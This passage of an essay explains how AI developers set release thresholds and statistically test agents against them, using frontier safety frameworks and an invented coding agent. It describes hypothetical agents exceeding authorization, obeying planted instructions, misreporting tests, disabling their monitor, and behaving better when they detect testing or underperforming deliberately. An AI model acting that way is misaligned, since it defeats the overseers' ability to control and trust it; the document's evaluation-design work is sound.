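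If the laboratory compares each version with the one before, the limit can rise to 8 in 10,000 at the next release, then 10, then 12. The fifth release could reach 14 in 10,000, three and a half times the original rate, even though every version passed. A fixed reference prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Old references get harder to recreate as people become used to newer tools, so a developer may prefer to keep comparing with the last version and add a fixed upper limit.

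A human expert is another possible reference, but equal rates do not mean equal harm. If engineers and the agent both exceed their authorization in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and the agent does fifty times as many tasks, it commits fifty times as many violations. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a limit on added risk should state the amount of added harm, not the percentage increase.

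Developers also compare a new model with what people can already get elsewhere. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes this comparison in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk.

Even if each release adds little risk, the overall result can be bad, because companies that measure themselves against one another can all lower their standards together. Koessler and colleagues worry especially about counting models that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the rest to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also warn that standards could weaken collectively.

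Anthropic allows such arguments but attaches conditions. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. When the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

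### Watching the rate of progress

Some dangers could lead to harm in too many ways for a developer to capture in a single formula. For example, if AI systems take over much of AI research, new models could arrive faster than anyone can build defences against them, which would make almost every other risk worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore bases its limit for automated AI research on the speed of progress. A company crosses the limit when its models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

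The paper measures improvement with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many separate tests. It tries the rule on Anthropic's models, using the company's own version of the index:

| Period | Score | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the earlier trend) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

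The later pace is 2.7 times the earlier one, well short of five.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI, whose threshold is a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, meaning two years of progress in one year. The two thresholds can amount to the same amount of extra progress. Three months at five times the usual pace gives 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than usual, and a year at double the pace also gives 12 extra months. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic gained about seven extra months of progress between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

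The trend has to come from a fixed period. If progress speeds up by 50% every year and the company always compares it with the year before, the ratio stays at 1.5. It never reaches five, even though after four years progress is five times as fast as at the start.

Even with a fixed trend, this kind of limit reacts late. The newest model's improvement came before that model could help with research, so the pace may already be higher by the time anyone calculates it. A company can also lower its measured pace by delaying a release. And the index doesn't separate progress that sped up because of AI from progress that sped up because the company bought more computers. Anthropic addresses this last problem by asking whether automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. In July 2026 it added that the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up the work but overall progress is steady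 or slowing because of other factors. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's rule also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 company filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about the company's expected progress and the earlier document is about a single model.

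METR also found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. A threshold that required a full year of doubled progress would probably not have been met by then. A threshold based on forecasts is hard to verify, since outsiders cannot check what a company expects. But Anthropic had reason not to rely on noticing an acceleration afterwards, because it admitted that it had not always spotted one promptly in the past, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

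### Violations that should never happen

For some violations, any noticeable rate is too high. The invented laboratory would not accept an agent that switches off its own monitor in 1 of 1,000 tasks, however small the average damage. No number of clean tests can show that a rate is exactly zero, so instead of a limit of zero, the laboratory can set a cap so low that a single confirmed case ends the agent's access.

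American aviation uses a cap of this sort. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so test flights alone could never confirm that the cap is met. The laboratory can't confirm its cap by testing alone either, so it also needs evidence from the system's design. If the agent's account has no permission to change the monitor, and a search for ways around this finds none, that is better evidence than any number of tasks in which the agent left the monitor alone.

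For cyber ability, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards the first time a model completes the simulated attack on a company network within a set computing budget. No model managed this before 2026, so the first success marks a real change, and nobody has to justify choosing a success rate of 5% over 10%. The rule has to specify the budget because models do better on this test with more computing, and the improvement shows no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times on the set budget might succeed on a larger one.

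To avoid acting on one lucky try, the paper requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the standard method it uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky try would still set off the trigger. That seems tolerable for a limit that only calls for stronger safeguards.

Whether a model meets a near-zero cap depends heavily on how it is tested. Tests designed to elicit escape attempts will produce more of them than ordinary work does, and a team that runs twice as many tests has a better chance of finding a violation. Unless the laboratory fixes the kind and number of tests beforehand, its most careful testers will block the most releases. It should also write down what counts as a violation. Otherwise, someone with a deadline will argue that restarting a monitor with different settings does not count as switching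 it off.

### Leaving a margin

A margin is the gap a developer deliberately leaves between the value that triggers action and the value it thinks is dangerous. One reason to leave a margin is that models improve between tests. Another is that testers may miss abilities that a determined user with better tools could bring out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking jobs that would take an expert 40 hours. The developer tests every four months, and in that time the length of job its models can handle doubles. Outsiders also often get models to do jobs twice as long as the developer's own testers manage. The developer should therefore act when its testers get a model to complete 10-hour jobs. Outsiders could already be using a model just below that level to do 20-hour jobs, and could be doing 40-hour jobs by the next test.

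Testers can underestimate what a model is able to do. In the simulated network attack, letting models use 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

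Google leaves a margin by setting "alert thresholds" below the levels of ability it considers critical. An alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold to keep what it calls its safety buffer. An alert leads to a closer study and a response plan, usually with stronger protections. But if the study finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test was too easy. Still, an alert does not by itself stop anything, and a reviewer should ask to see each change to the threshold and the reason for it.

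Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in scale and acts when a model is within six times the dangerous scale, a model that narrowly passes one test cannot reach the dangerous scale before the next. However, the dangerous scale is hard to determine. Anthropic found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence. It dropped the number in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no numerical margin and relies on the developer making a strong argument that the risk is contained.

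Dropping a number that nobody could measure was honest, but outsiders can no longer check whether the distance is shrinking from one model to the next. A rough estimate with a wide range would have let them check this in part.

Koessler and colleagues advise a larger margin when the harm would be severe or irreversible. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further and requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. But wide margins also hold back models that would have been safe.

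### Two limits for the coding agent

The laboratory can now set limits for two of its measures by working back from harm and by comparing the new agent with the previous version. Suppose it will tolerate $200,000 a year in expected damage from giving the agent internet access, and allots half to unauthorized actions and half to planted instructions. It assumes that a violation caught by the monitor does no damage.

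| | Exceeding authorization | Obeying planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per year | 50,000 tasks | 2,000 attempts |
| Violations the monitor misses | 5% | 5% |
| Missed violations that do serious damage | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of serious damage | $1 million | $1 million |
| Rate at which expected damage reaches $100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| **Limit from harm, with a twofold margin** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 100** |
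| Rate for the previous version | 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 |
| Allowed increase (d) | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 100 |
| **Limit from comparison** | **6 in 10,000** | **3.5 in 100** |

For authorization, the expected damage is 50,000 × rate × 0.05 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $50 million times the rate. The damage reaches $100,000 at a rate of 0.002, or 1 in 500. Halving that rate for the margin gives the laboratory's original limit of 1 in 1,000.

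For authorization, the comparison with the agent's predecessor is stricter than the limit based on harm. An agent that exceeds its authorization in 8 of 10,000 tasks would meet the harm limit, but that rate is twice its predecessor's. The laboratory might still let it online, though it would want to know what went wrong in training.

For planted instructions, comparison with the previous version gives a limit of 3.5 in 100, which is far too lenient. It is above the rate at which the damage becomes intolerable, because the previous version was never good enough to go online without asking permission. The laboratory therefore requires the model to meet the limits based on harm, and treats a failed comparison as a reason to investigate.

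The limits also depend on one another. If the monitor misses 20% of real violations instead of 5%, damage from unauthorized actions becomes intolerable at a rate of 1 in 2,000, so an agent at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would act without authorization twice as often as the laboratory can accept. The same happens if the monitor works as expected but the agent does 200,000 tasks a year. The laboratory should therefore write the expected number of tasks next to the limit and recalculate when use grows.

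The other measures need different reasoning. Nobody at the laboratory can say how much harm a misreported test does, so it is more useful to compare the agent with engineers. If spot checks show that engineers misreport about 1 in 1,000 tasks, the laboratory can require a lower rate from the agent on the same work. For the halt, staff might estimate that the agent would need two minutes to copy the main code repository to an outside server, and set the limit at half that, 60 seconds. No halt is fast enough to stop a password leaking in a single request, which is another reason to keep passwords off the agent's machines.

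### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Nothing in the table justifies the $200,000. Part of that damage would fall on other people, such as the owner of a website that the agent breaks into, and they had no say in the number. One objection to thresholds is that they make a political judgement about whose risk is acceptable look like an engineering decision.

The objection is right that the number depends on value judgments. Koessler and colleagues accept that someone has to judge how much a life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Copying a threshold from another industry does not settle these questions, because existing thresholds differ so much. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Borrowing a figure from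 the law can also mislead. California's legislature used $1 billion to define a catastrophe from one incident, not to set an acceptable amount of damage from AI each year.

However, a company that refuses to write down a number still makes the judgement every time it releases a model. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating the tolerance lets outsiders scrutinize it and see when a company weakens it. They graded the policies of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining the risk the company would tolerate. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This leaves the website owner very little to dispute, whereas they could challenge a figure such as $200,000.

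This reply assumes that the company estimates the risk honestly. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to estimate the risk just under the limit, and a calculation makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate different steps, so that none of them can steer the total. They also think that until risk estimates become more reliable, they should inform decisions but not settle them. At the least, a company should publish its inputs along with its limit, because a critic who sees only "1 in 1,000" cannot tell that it depends on a guess that 2% of missed violations do serious damage.

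Being able to criticize a number also gives people less influence than helping to set it. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set the acceptable level of risk, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on the public. Responsibility can sensibly be divided, with the laboratory deciding how much damage to its own systems it will accept and a regulator deciding how much damage the laboratory may risk doing to everyone else. The laboratory's engineers would then work out what each total means for the agent.

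## Combining the results and counting the errors

The laboratory can only estimate the agent's true rate of unauthorized actions by counting how often the agent exceeds its authorization in a limited number of tests, and that count depends partly on luck. An agent outside a limit may pass by luck and go online (a false pass), and an agent within every limit may fail by bad luck (a false block). The laboratory can calculate how often its gate will produce each error, and should do so while it can still change the number of tests.

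### Starting from the assumption that the agent is unsafe

In a statistical test, the laboratory starts with an assumption and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. For a gate, the assumption should be that the agent is outside at least one limit. Testing at the 5% level means rejecting this assumption only when an unsafe agent would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well.

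Assuming instead that the agent is safe until the tests show otherwise would reward poor testing. A laboratory that ran only ten tasks would almost never catch an agent that exceeds its authorization in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, so nearly every such agent would go online. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a model update that did slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 groups of test questions, with 512 questions in each group. A rule that blocked the update only if the tests detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every group.

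### Why five tests at 5% give 5% overall

Suppose the laboratory tests each of its five limits separately at the 5% level, and approves the agent only if it passes every test. An agent outside at least one limit is then approved at most 5% of the time.

To see why, take an agent that is outside the authorization limit. It cannot go online without passing the authorization test, which it does at most 5% of the time. Passing all five tests cannot be more likely than passing that one:

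P(passes all five) ≤ P(passes the authorization test) ≤ 5%

The same argument applies to an agent outside any other limit. It doesn't depend on the number of tests or on whether they are independent, so the result would also hold for fifty related tests.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The assumption being tested is a union, that the agent is unsafe in at least one of five ways, and the gate opens only if the laboratory rejects all five, which is the intersection. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved the general result and applied it to upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A realistic statistical model of all nine together would be very hard to build, but the rule only requires a valid test for each. Berger also showed that, under stricter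 conditions, no other rule with the same protection against accepting bad fabric has a lower risk of rejecting good fabric, as long as the other rule never fails a fabric because one of its results improved.

It is tempting to multiply the five error rates, which gives 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. That figure is right only for an agent just outside all five limits, and only if the tests are independent. An agent with a single fault may pass the other four tests almost every time:

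| Number of limits the agent is just outside | Chance that it passes all five tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 0.00003% |

The table assumes that the tests are independent and that an agent always passes the tests for the limits it meets. Berger points out that the hardest product to catch is one that narrowly fails a single standard and is very good on all the others.

Drug regulators have had to settle the same question. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes an approach that accepts a migraine drug only if it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The guidance calls such outcomes co-primary endpoints and lets companies test each one at the usual significance level without correcting for the number of tests.

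*Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* (2022), by the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich, argues that testing each outcome at 2.5% is too strict when a drug must pass on both. If the two tests are independent, a drug with no effect on either outcome would pass both only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each outcome at about 15.8% would raise that rate to 2.5% (0.158 × 0.158), and more good drugs would pass.

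But a drug that relieves pain and does nothing for nausea would pass the pain test almost every time, so it would win approval nearly 15.8% of the time. The economists accept that the usual level is right if the regulator wants assurance about each outcome, and a developer that requires every safety test to pass wants the same assurance. With five tests, each could have a 55% error rate under their calculation, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. An agent that met every limit except the one on authorization could then go online more than half the time. The FDA rejects even a small loosening, from 5% to 6% or 7%.

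A laboratory can also make its tests stricter than necessary. Many researchers divide 5% by the number of tests, a precaution called the Bonferroni correction. This makes sense when passing any one test is enough, because each test adds another chance of a false success. A gate that requires passing all five tests gives an unsafe agent no such extra chances, so testing each limit at 1% would only block more safe agents.

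### What the rule costs safe agents

If a safe agent has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so a gate that requires all five wrongly blocks it 41% of the time. For a safe agent to get through the gate 90% of the time, it needs about a 98% chance of passing each test (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

The 98% figure also holds if the tests' results are correlated. The chance of failing at least one test is never more than the sum of the chances of failing each one, so five tests that each wrongly fail a safe agent 2% of the time together block it at most 10% of the time.

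The guidance on drug trials gives a similar example. If each of two independent outcomes has an 80% chance of showing a real benefit, a trial has only a 64% chance of showing both. Raising each chance to about 90% brings the chance of showing both back to roughly 80%, but the trial then needs more patients. The FDA therefore advises companies to think carefully before requiring more than two outcomes. A laboratory that tests software can usually run another thousand tasks far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit another thousand patients, so it can require more conditions.

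Spotify's rule for releasing app changes treats the two kinds of error separately. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes experiments in which some users get a change and others do not. The core of the rule is to release the change only if at least one "success metric" improves and no "guardrail metric" gets worse by more than a set amount. For example, a team might try to increase the minutes of music people play, with podcast minutes as a guardrail.

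Any one success metric can justify a release, so Spotify divides the allowed 5% false-positive rate among them. The guardrails must all pass, so they need no such correction, but they need larger samples. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten will pass it less than 11% of the time. In a simulation with five independent guardrails, a good change passed all of them 33% of the time before the researchers enlarged the samples to allow for this, and 87% of the time afterwards.

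Schultzberg and colleagues also find that teams hesitate to include guardrails that need very large samples. If managers then consider the missing measure informally, they still run the risk without knowing how large it is. An AI laboratory is similarly tempted to drop an expensive measure from its gate.

### How many tasks the laboratory needs

To test at the 5% level whether the agent exceeds its authorization in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, the laboratory can run 2,995 independent tasks and require that none contains a violation. An agent exactly at the limit completes n such tasks without a violation with probability 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995.

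After n clean tasks, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) used calculations like these to examine eight widely used sets of test questions for AI models. The largest had 2,100 questions, too few for even a perfect result to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 174. But a limit of 1 in 100 needs only 299 questions, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

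According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, many teams require a catastrophic error rate below 0.1% on high-risk scenarios, the same limit as the laboratory's. To show that its rate is below this limit at the 5% significance level, a team needs nearly 3,000 scenarios with no catastrophes.

Requiring a perfect result is hard on safe agents. Suppose an agent exceeds its authorization in 2 of 10,000 tasks, five times better than the limit. It gets through 2,995 tasks without a violation only about 55% of the time. The laboratory can do better by running more tasks and allowing a few violations:

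| Violations allowed | Tasks needed | An agent at 2 in 10,000 passes | An agent at 4 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 87% | 54% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 98% | 75% |

An agent exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time in every row, so the longer and shorter tests protect equally well against a false pass. The right-hand column uses the rate of the agent's previous version. Even the longest of these tests would block a successor with the same rate a quarter of the time, although that rate is well within the limit.

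The same arithmetic applies to most of the other conditions. The laboratory can check for misreporting on the same 2,995 tasks. It needs 299 attempts to test the limit of 1 in 100 on planted instructions, and 59 staged violations to show that the monitor misses fewer than 5%.

Suppose the agent is five times better than the limit on all three of its own measures, and the monitor misses only 1% of violations. If the laboratory allows no failures, each of the four tests passes about 55% of the time. If the tests are independent, they all pass only 9% of the time, so the gate would usually block an excellent agent. Allowing up to five failures in each test raises the chance that all four pass to about 92%, but the laboratory then needs about 10,510 tasks, 1,049 attempts with planted instructions and 208 staged violations.

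The halt condition is flawed because it requires a halt within 60 seconds in every drill but does not set the number of drills. If the staff ran only three drills, a halt that fails 63% of the time would still succeed in all of them about 5% of the time. The staff would need 59 successful drills to show a failure rate below 5%.

### When 2,995 tasks are worth fewer

These calculations treat every task as a fresh, independent trial. A laboratory that writes 120 tasks and makes 25 small variations of each has 3,000 tasks, but an agent that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters:

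effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 tasks give about as much information as 880 independent ones. A clean result would support a limit of about 1 in 300, which is much weaker than 1 in 1,000. The correction is approximate, but clusters always make a clean result less informative than the number of tasks suggests.

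Kaur gives a similar warning about attacks by human experts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply, has made one attempt. An attempt counts as a second one only if someone starts again without using what the first revealed.

The people or programs that grade the results may also miss violations. If they notice half of them, a clean result on 2,995 tasks shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 500. The laboratory can estimate how many they miss by slipping known violations into the records, as it already does to test the monitor.

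*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) discusses multilevel splitting, which can reduce the number of tests needed. Testers break a rare event into stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Suppose the agent finds a stray password in 1 of 50 tasks and exceeds its authorization only by using one. If it exceeds its authorization in 1 of 1,000 tasks overall, it does so in 1 of 20 tasks with a stray password. If the laboratory puts a password in every test task, it needs only 59 clean results instead of 2,995. This assumes that the agent never breaks the rules in any other way, which the laboratory should check on ordinary tasks.

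Evidence from the system's design, which the near-zero caps already depend on, can also reduce the number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that if developers can prove failure is impossible in all but a fraction w of cases, they only need to test that fraction, which reduces the number of runs to w times the original.

Suppose the laboratory wants to show that the agent switches off its monitor in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. Testing alone would take about 300,000 tasks in which the agent never switches it off. If the agent's permissions make switching it off impossible in 95% of tasks, about 15,000 such tests on the remaining 5% are enough.

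### Testing again after a failure

An unsafe agent that fails a test may pass if the laboratory repeats the test. If the agent has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team under pressure can sincerely believe that each failure was bad luck.

Extending a test that has gone badly has the same effect. Suppose the laboratory plans for 2,995 clean tasks and finds one violation. It then notices that one violation would be acceptable in 4,750 tasks, and runs the extra 1,755. An agent exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The laboratory therefore has to choose the number of tasks and the number of allowed violations before it starts. (Watching live data continuously requires different rules.)

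Trying many versions of an agent is riskier still. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidate models, all of them harmful. Releasing any candidate that passed at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by 100, and so testing each candidate at 0.05%, reduced this to 3.0%. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, is right in this case because any one of the candidates could be released if it passed.

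A simpler solution is to choose the best version using separate development tests and submit only that one to the gate. If it fails, the developer keeps the existing model. A repaired version counts as a new attempt and normally needs new test data, because engineers who have studied the failures may have fixed the agent only for the tasks it failed.

The laboratory can allow for repairs by dividing the 5% among attempts in advance. It might test the first version at 2.5%, the second at 1.25%, and each later version at half the previous level, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many versions it tries. For the authorization limit, the first attempt would require 3,688 tasks without a violation, and the second would require 4,380. Because each failure makes the next test harder, engineers also have a reason to fix the agent properly before they resubmit it.

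Sometimes a test fails because of a fault in the test itself, such as a server crashing halfway through a task. Similarly, a drug batch can fail a laboratory check because of a laboratory error. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells manufacturers not to blame the laboratory unless an investigation clearly establishes what went wrong there. They must keep a written record of the investigation and should treat frequent laboratory errors as a sign of poor training, equipment or work.

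An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule and check whether the fault also affected successful tests. If a server problem invalidates the tasks in which the agent broke the rules, it probably also invalidates some of those in which it followed them, and discarding only the failures amounts to giving the agent another try.

### When one fault affects several tests

The intersection-union result holds even if the tests are related, but only if each one is accurate for the limit it covers. If an agent behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested, its chance of passing may be far above 5%. The same fault can affect every other test of the agent's behaviour, so it is a common cause of error.

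Suppose the laboratory has two independent checks on whether an agent exceeds its authorization, and each misses 10% of unsafe agents. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Now add a 5% chance that an unsafe agent recognizes both checks and behaves well throughout. The combined miss rate becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%

A third check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 5.1%, and no number of further checks could bring it below 5%. Making the tests more realistic would help much more. If the chance that an agent recognizes it is being tested fell from 5% to 2%, two checks would miss about 3% of unsafe agents. Kaur uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

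Two tests can also be wrong together for more ordinary reasons. They may use the same faulty grading program, or the agent may have seen the tasks from both during training. A laboratory can look for these shared causes by listing what its tests have in common, including software, data and staff.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* calculates what happens when tests merely tend to make the same mistakes. In its model, every test is an imperfect check of the same requirement. Each misses a bad model 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time, and there are 100 bad models for every good one. The developer releases only models that pass every test, and wants 99% of those to be good:

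| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The correlation is between the underlying scores of models of the same quality, and developers rarely measure it. If they guess too low, they can overestimate the share of passing models that are good. In another example, with 12 tests and 49 bad models for every good one, a team that assumes a correlation of 0.2 expects 94% of the models that pass to be good. If the correlation is actually 0.4, only 62% are.

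This is consistent with Berger's result, which holds for any correlation, because the tests are different. In Berger's setting, one accurate test for each limit is enough to keep false passes at 5%. A developer whose tests each miss 30% of bad models has to rely on several tests catching what the others miss, and correlation makes this less likely. In the paper, requirements that are each mandatory still belong in separate checks that must all pass, so its findings are not an argument against the laboratory's gate. They do show that a developer should not try to make up for a weak authorization test by adding ten similar ones.

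METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. It applies a conjunctive rule to tests of ability. A developer chooses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as mathematics, programming, biology and hacking, and sets a limit for each. The model must score below every limit, and the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, stricter rules take effect, with more thorough tests and possibly stronger protections.

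A false block does relatively little harm here, because its immediate result is closer testing, so the developer can set many conditions and low limits. But common causes are a serious problem for this gate, since a developer who uses the model badly will get low scores on every benchmark at once. To reduce this risk, METR asks developers to try several ways of connecting the model to tools, train it to use them, and read its transcripts for simple mistakes. These steps would also make it easier to notice a model that was deliberately doing badly, but they could not guarantee it.

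### How likely a model that passes is to be safe

A false-pass rate of 5% means that 5% of unsafe agents pass. The share of passing agents that are unsafe can be much higher, because it also depends on how many unsafe agents the laboratory tests. Suppose it tests 100 agents over several years, of which 80 are just outside a limit and 20 are within every limit. About 4 of the unsafe agents pass. If 59% of safe agents pass the gate, about 12 of them go online too, so about a quarter of the agents that go online are unsafe.

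If the laboratory runs longer tests that let through 90% of safe agents, 18 safe agents pass, and the unsafe share of passing agents falls to 18%. Reducing false blocks therefore makes a pass more trustworthy, even though the same number of unsafe agents get through. Training better agents would also help, because fewer unsafe ones would reach the gate.

A 5% level isn't necessarily right for every gate. Kaur suggests setting the required strength of evidence by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe agent with the harm of delaying a safe one. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as harmful, and the laboratory thinks the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, it should release the agent only if the evidence makes "safe" at least 100 times as likely as "unsafe".

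How much testing this takes depends on which failure rates the laboratory counts as safe and unsafe. If an unsafe agent exceeds its authorization in 1 of 1,000 tasks and a safe one in 1 of 2,000, the laboratory needs 9,204 clean tasks to reach odds of 100 to 1. The 2,995 clean tasks that satisfy the 5% test give odds of only about 4.5 to 1. A laboratory that stops there needs other evidence that the agent is safe, or a reason to think a false pass would do less damage.

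## Taking the release decision

The error rates calculated for the gate hold only if the laboratory runs the tests it planned, on the agent it will actually release, and then accepts the result. That gets hard near a launch, when engineers have finished the agent and colleagues are waiting to use it. The laboratory should therefore agree on a procedure before anyone knows whether the agent will pass:

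1. Write down the conditions, the tests and the number of failures allowed.
2. Freeze the version of the agent that will go online.
3. Test that version and no other.
4. Record every test run, including abandoned ones.
5. Name the people who may block the release and the people who may override a failed condition.
6. Publish the reasons for the decision.

### Fixing the conditions and the version

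*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a small system for running AI agents. Its developer writes the tests for each new ability before building that ability, so an agent that can modify itself never chooses the standard its changes must meet. The laboratory's agent already exists, but the laboratory can still write its test plan before seeing the results. For authorization, the plan might read: "The agent passes if it commits at most five violations in 10,510 tasks. A task is void only if the server log shows a crash."

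The plan also needs a realistic schedule. If each task takes half an hour and the laboratory runs 50 at once, 10,510 tasks take about 105 hours. Staff then have to check the results, and after any failure they have to make repairs and test again. If the schedule has room for only one attempt, any failure delays the launch, which gives people a reason to explain the failure away.

Testing schedules vary widely in practice. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. A few months earlier, testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure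 as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Freezing a version means saving the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) along with the agent's standing instructions, tools and account permissions, because all of these affect its behaviour. The laboratory can compute a digital fingerprint of these files and check it again on release day. If an engineer has changed one line of the instructions in the meantime, the fingerprint will differ, and the test results will be for a different version from the one being released.

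A former OpenAI technical employee criticized the company for testing intermediate versions of a model still in development, calling it bad practice, The Decoder reports. OpenAI maintained that those versions were nearly identical to the final ones. That may be true, but confirming it for a rare violation would take thousands of tasks on the final version, and a developer who has to run those anyway may as well use them as the release test.

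### Recording every run

A simple way to keep track of test runs is to give each one a number before it starts. If the numbers go up to 14 and the people deciding on release receive 11 reports, they know to ask about the other three. A server may have crashed, or somebody may have stopped a run that was going badly and started again, which gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass.

The records are of little use if someone can edit them afterwards, so the laboratory should keep them in write-once storage. It can store its test plan there too, to prove the plan's date.

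### Who may block and who may override

An override changes the gate's rule from "all five pass" to "all five pass, or somebody senior decides to go ahead anyway". An agent just outside one limit gets through the tests at most 5% of the time. If managers override one in ten of its failures, its chance of going online becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%

The laboratory would have nearly tripled its rate of false passes without changing any of the tests. It might still want an override, for example if it needs the agent to repair a security hole that somebody is already exploiting. Each override should require a written reason, an end date and two signatures, neither from the person responsible for the launch. The laboratory could rule out overrides entirely for the near-zero caps, such as the one on switching off the monitor.

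A veto is safer to hand out, because its worst result is a delay, but it can delay safe agents too. If five people can each block the release, and each would independently block 5% of safe agents by mistake, only 77% of safe agents would get past all five. The laboratory can shorten these delays by letting a veto hold the release for, say, a week while staff investigate the objection.

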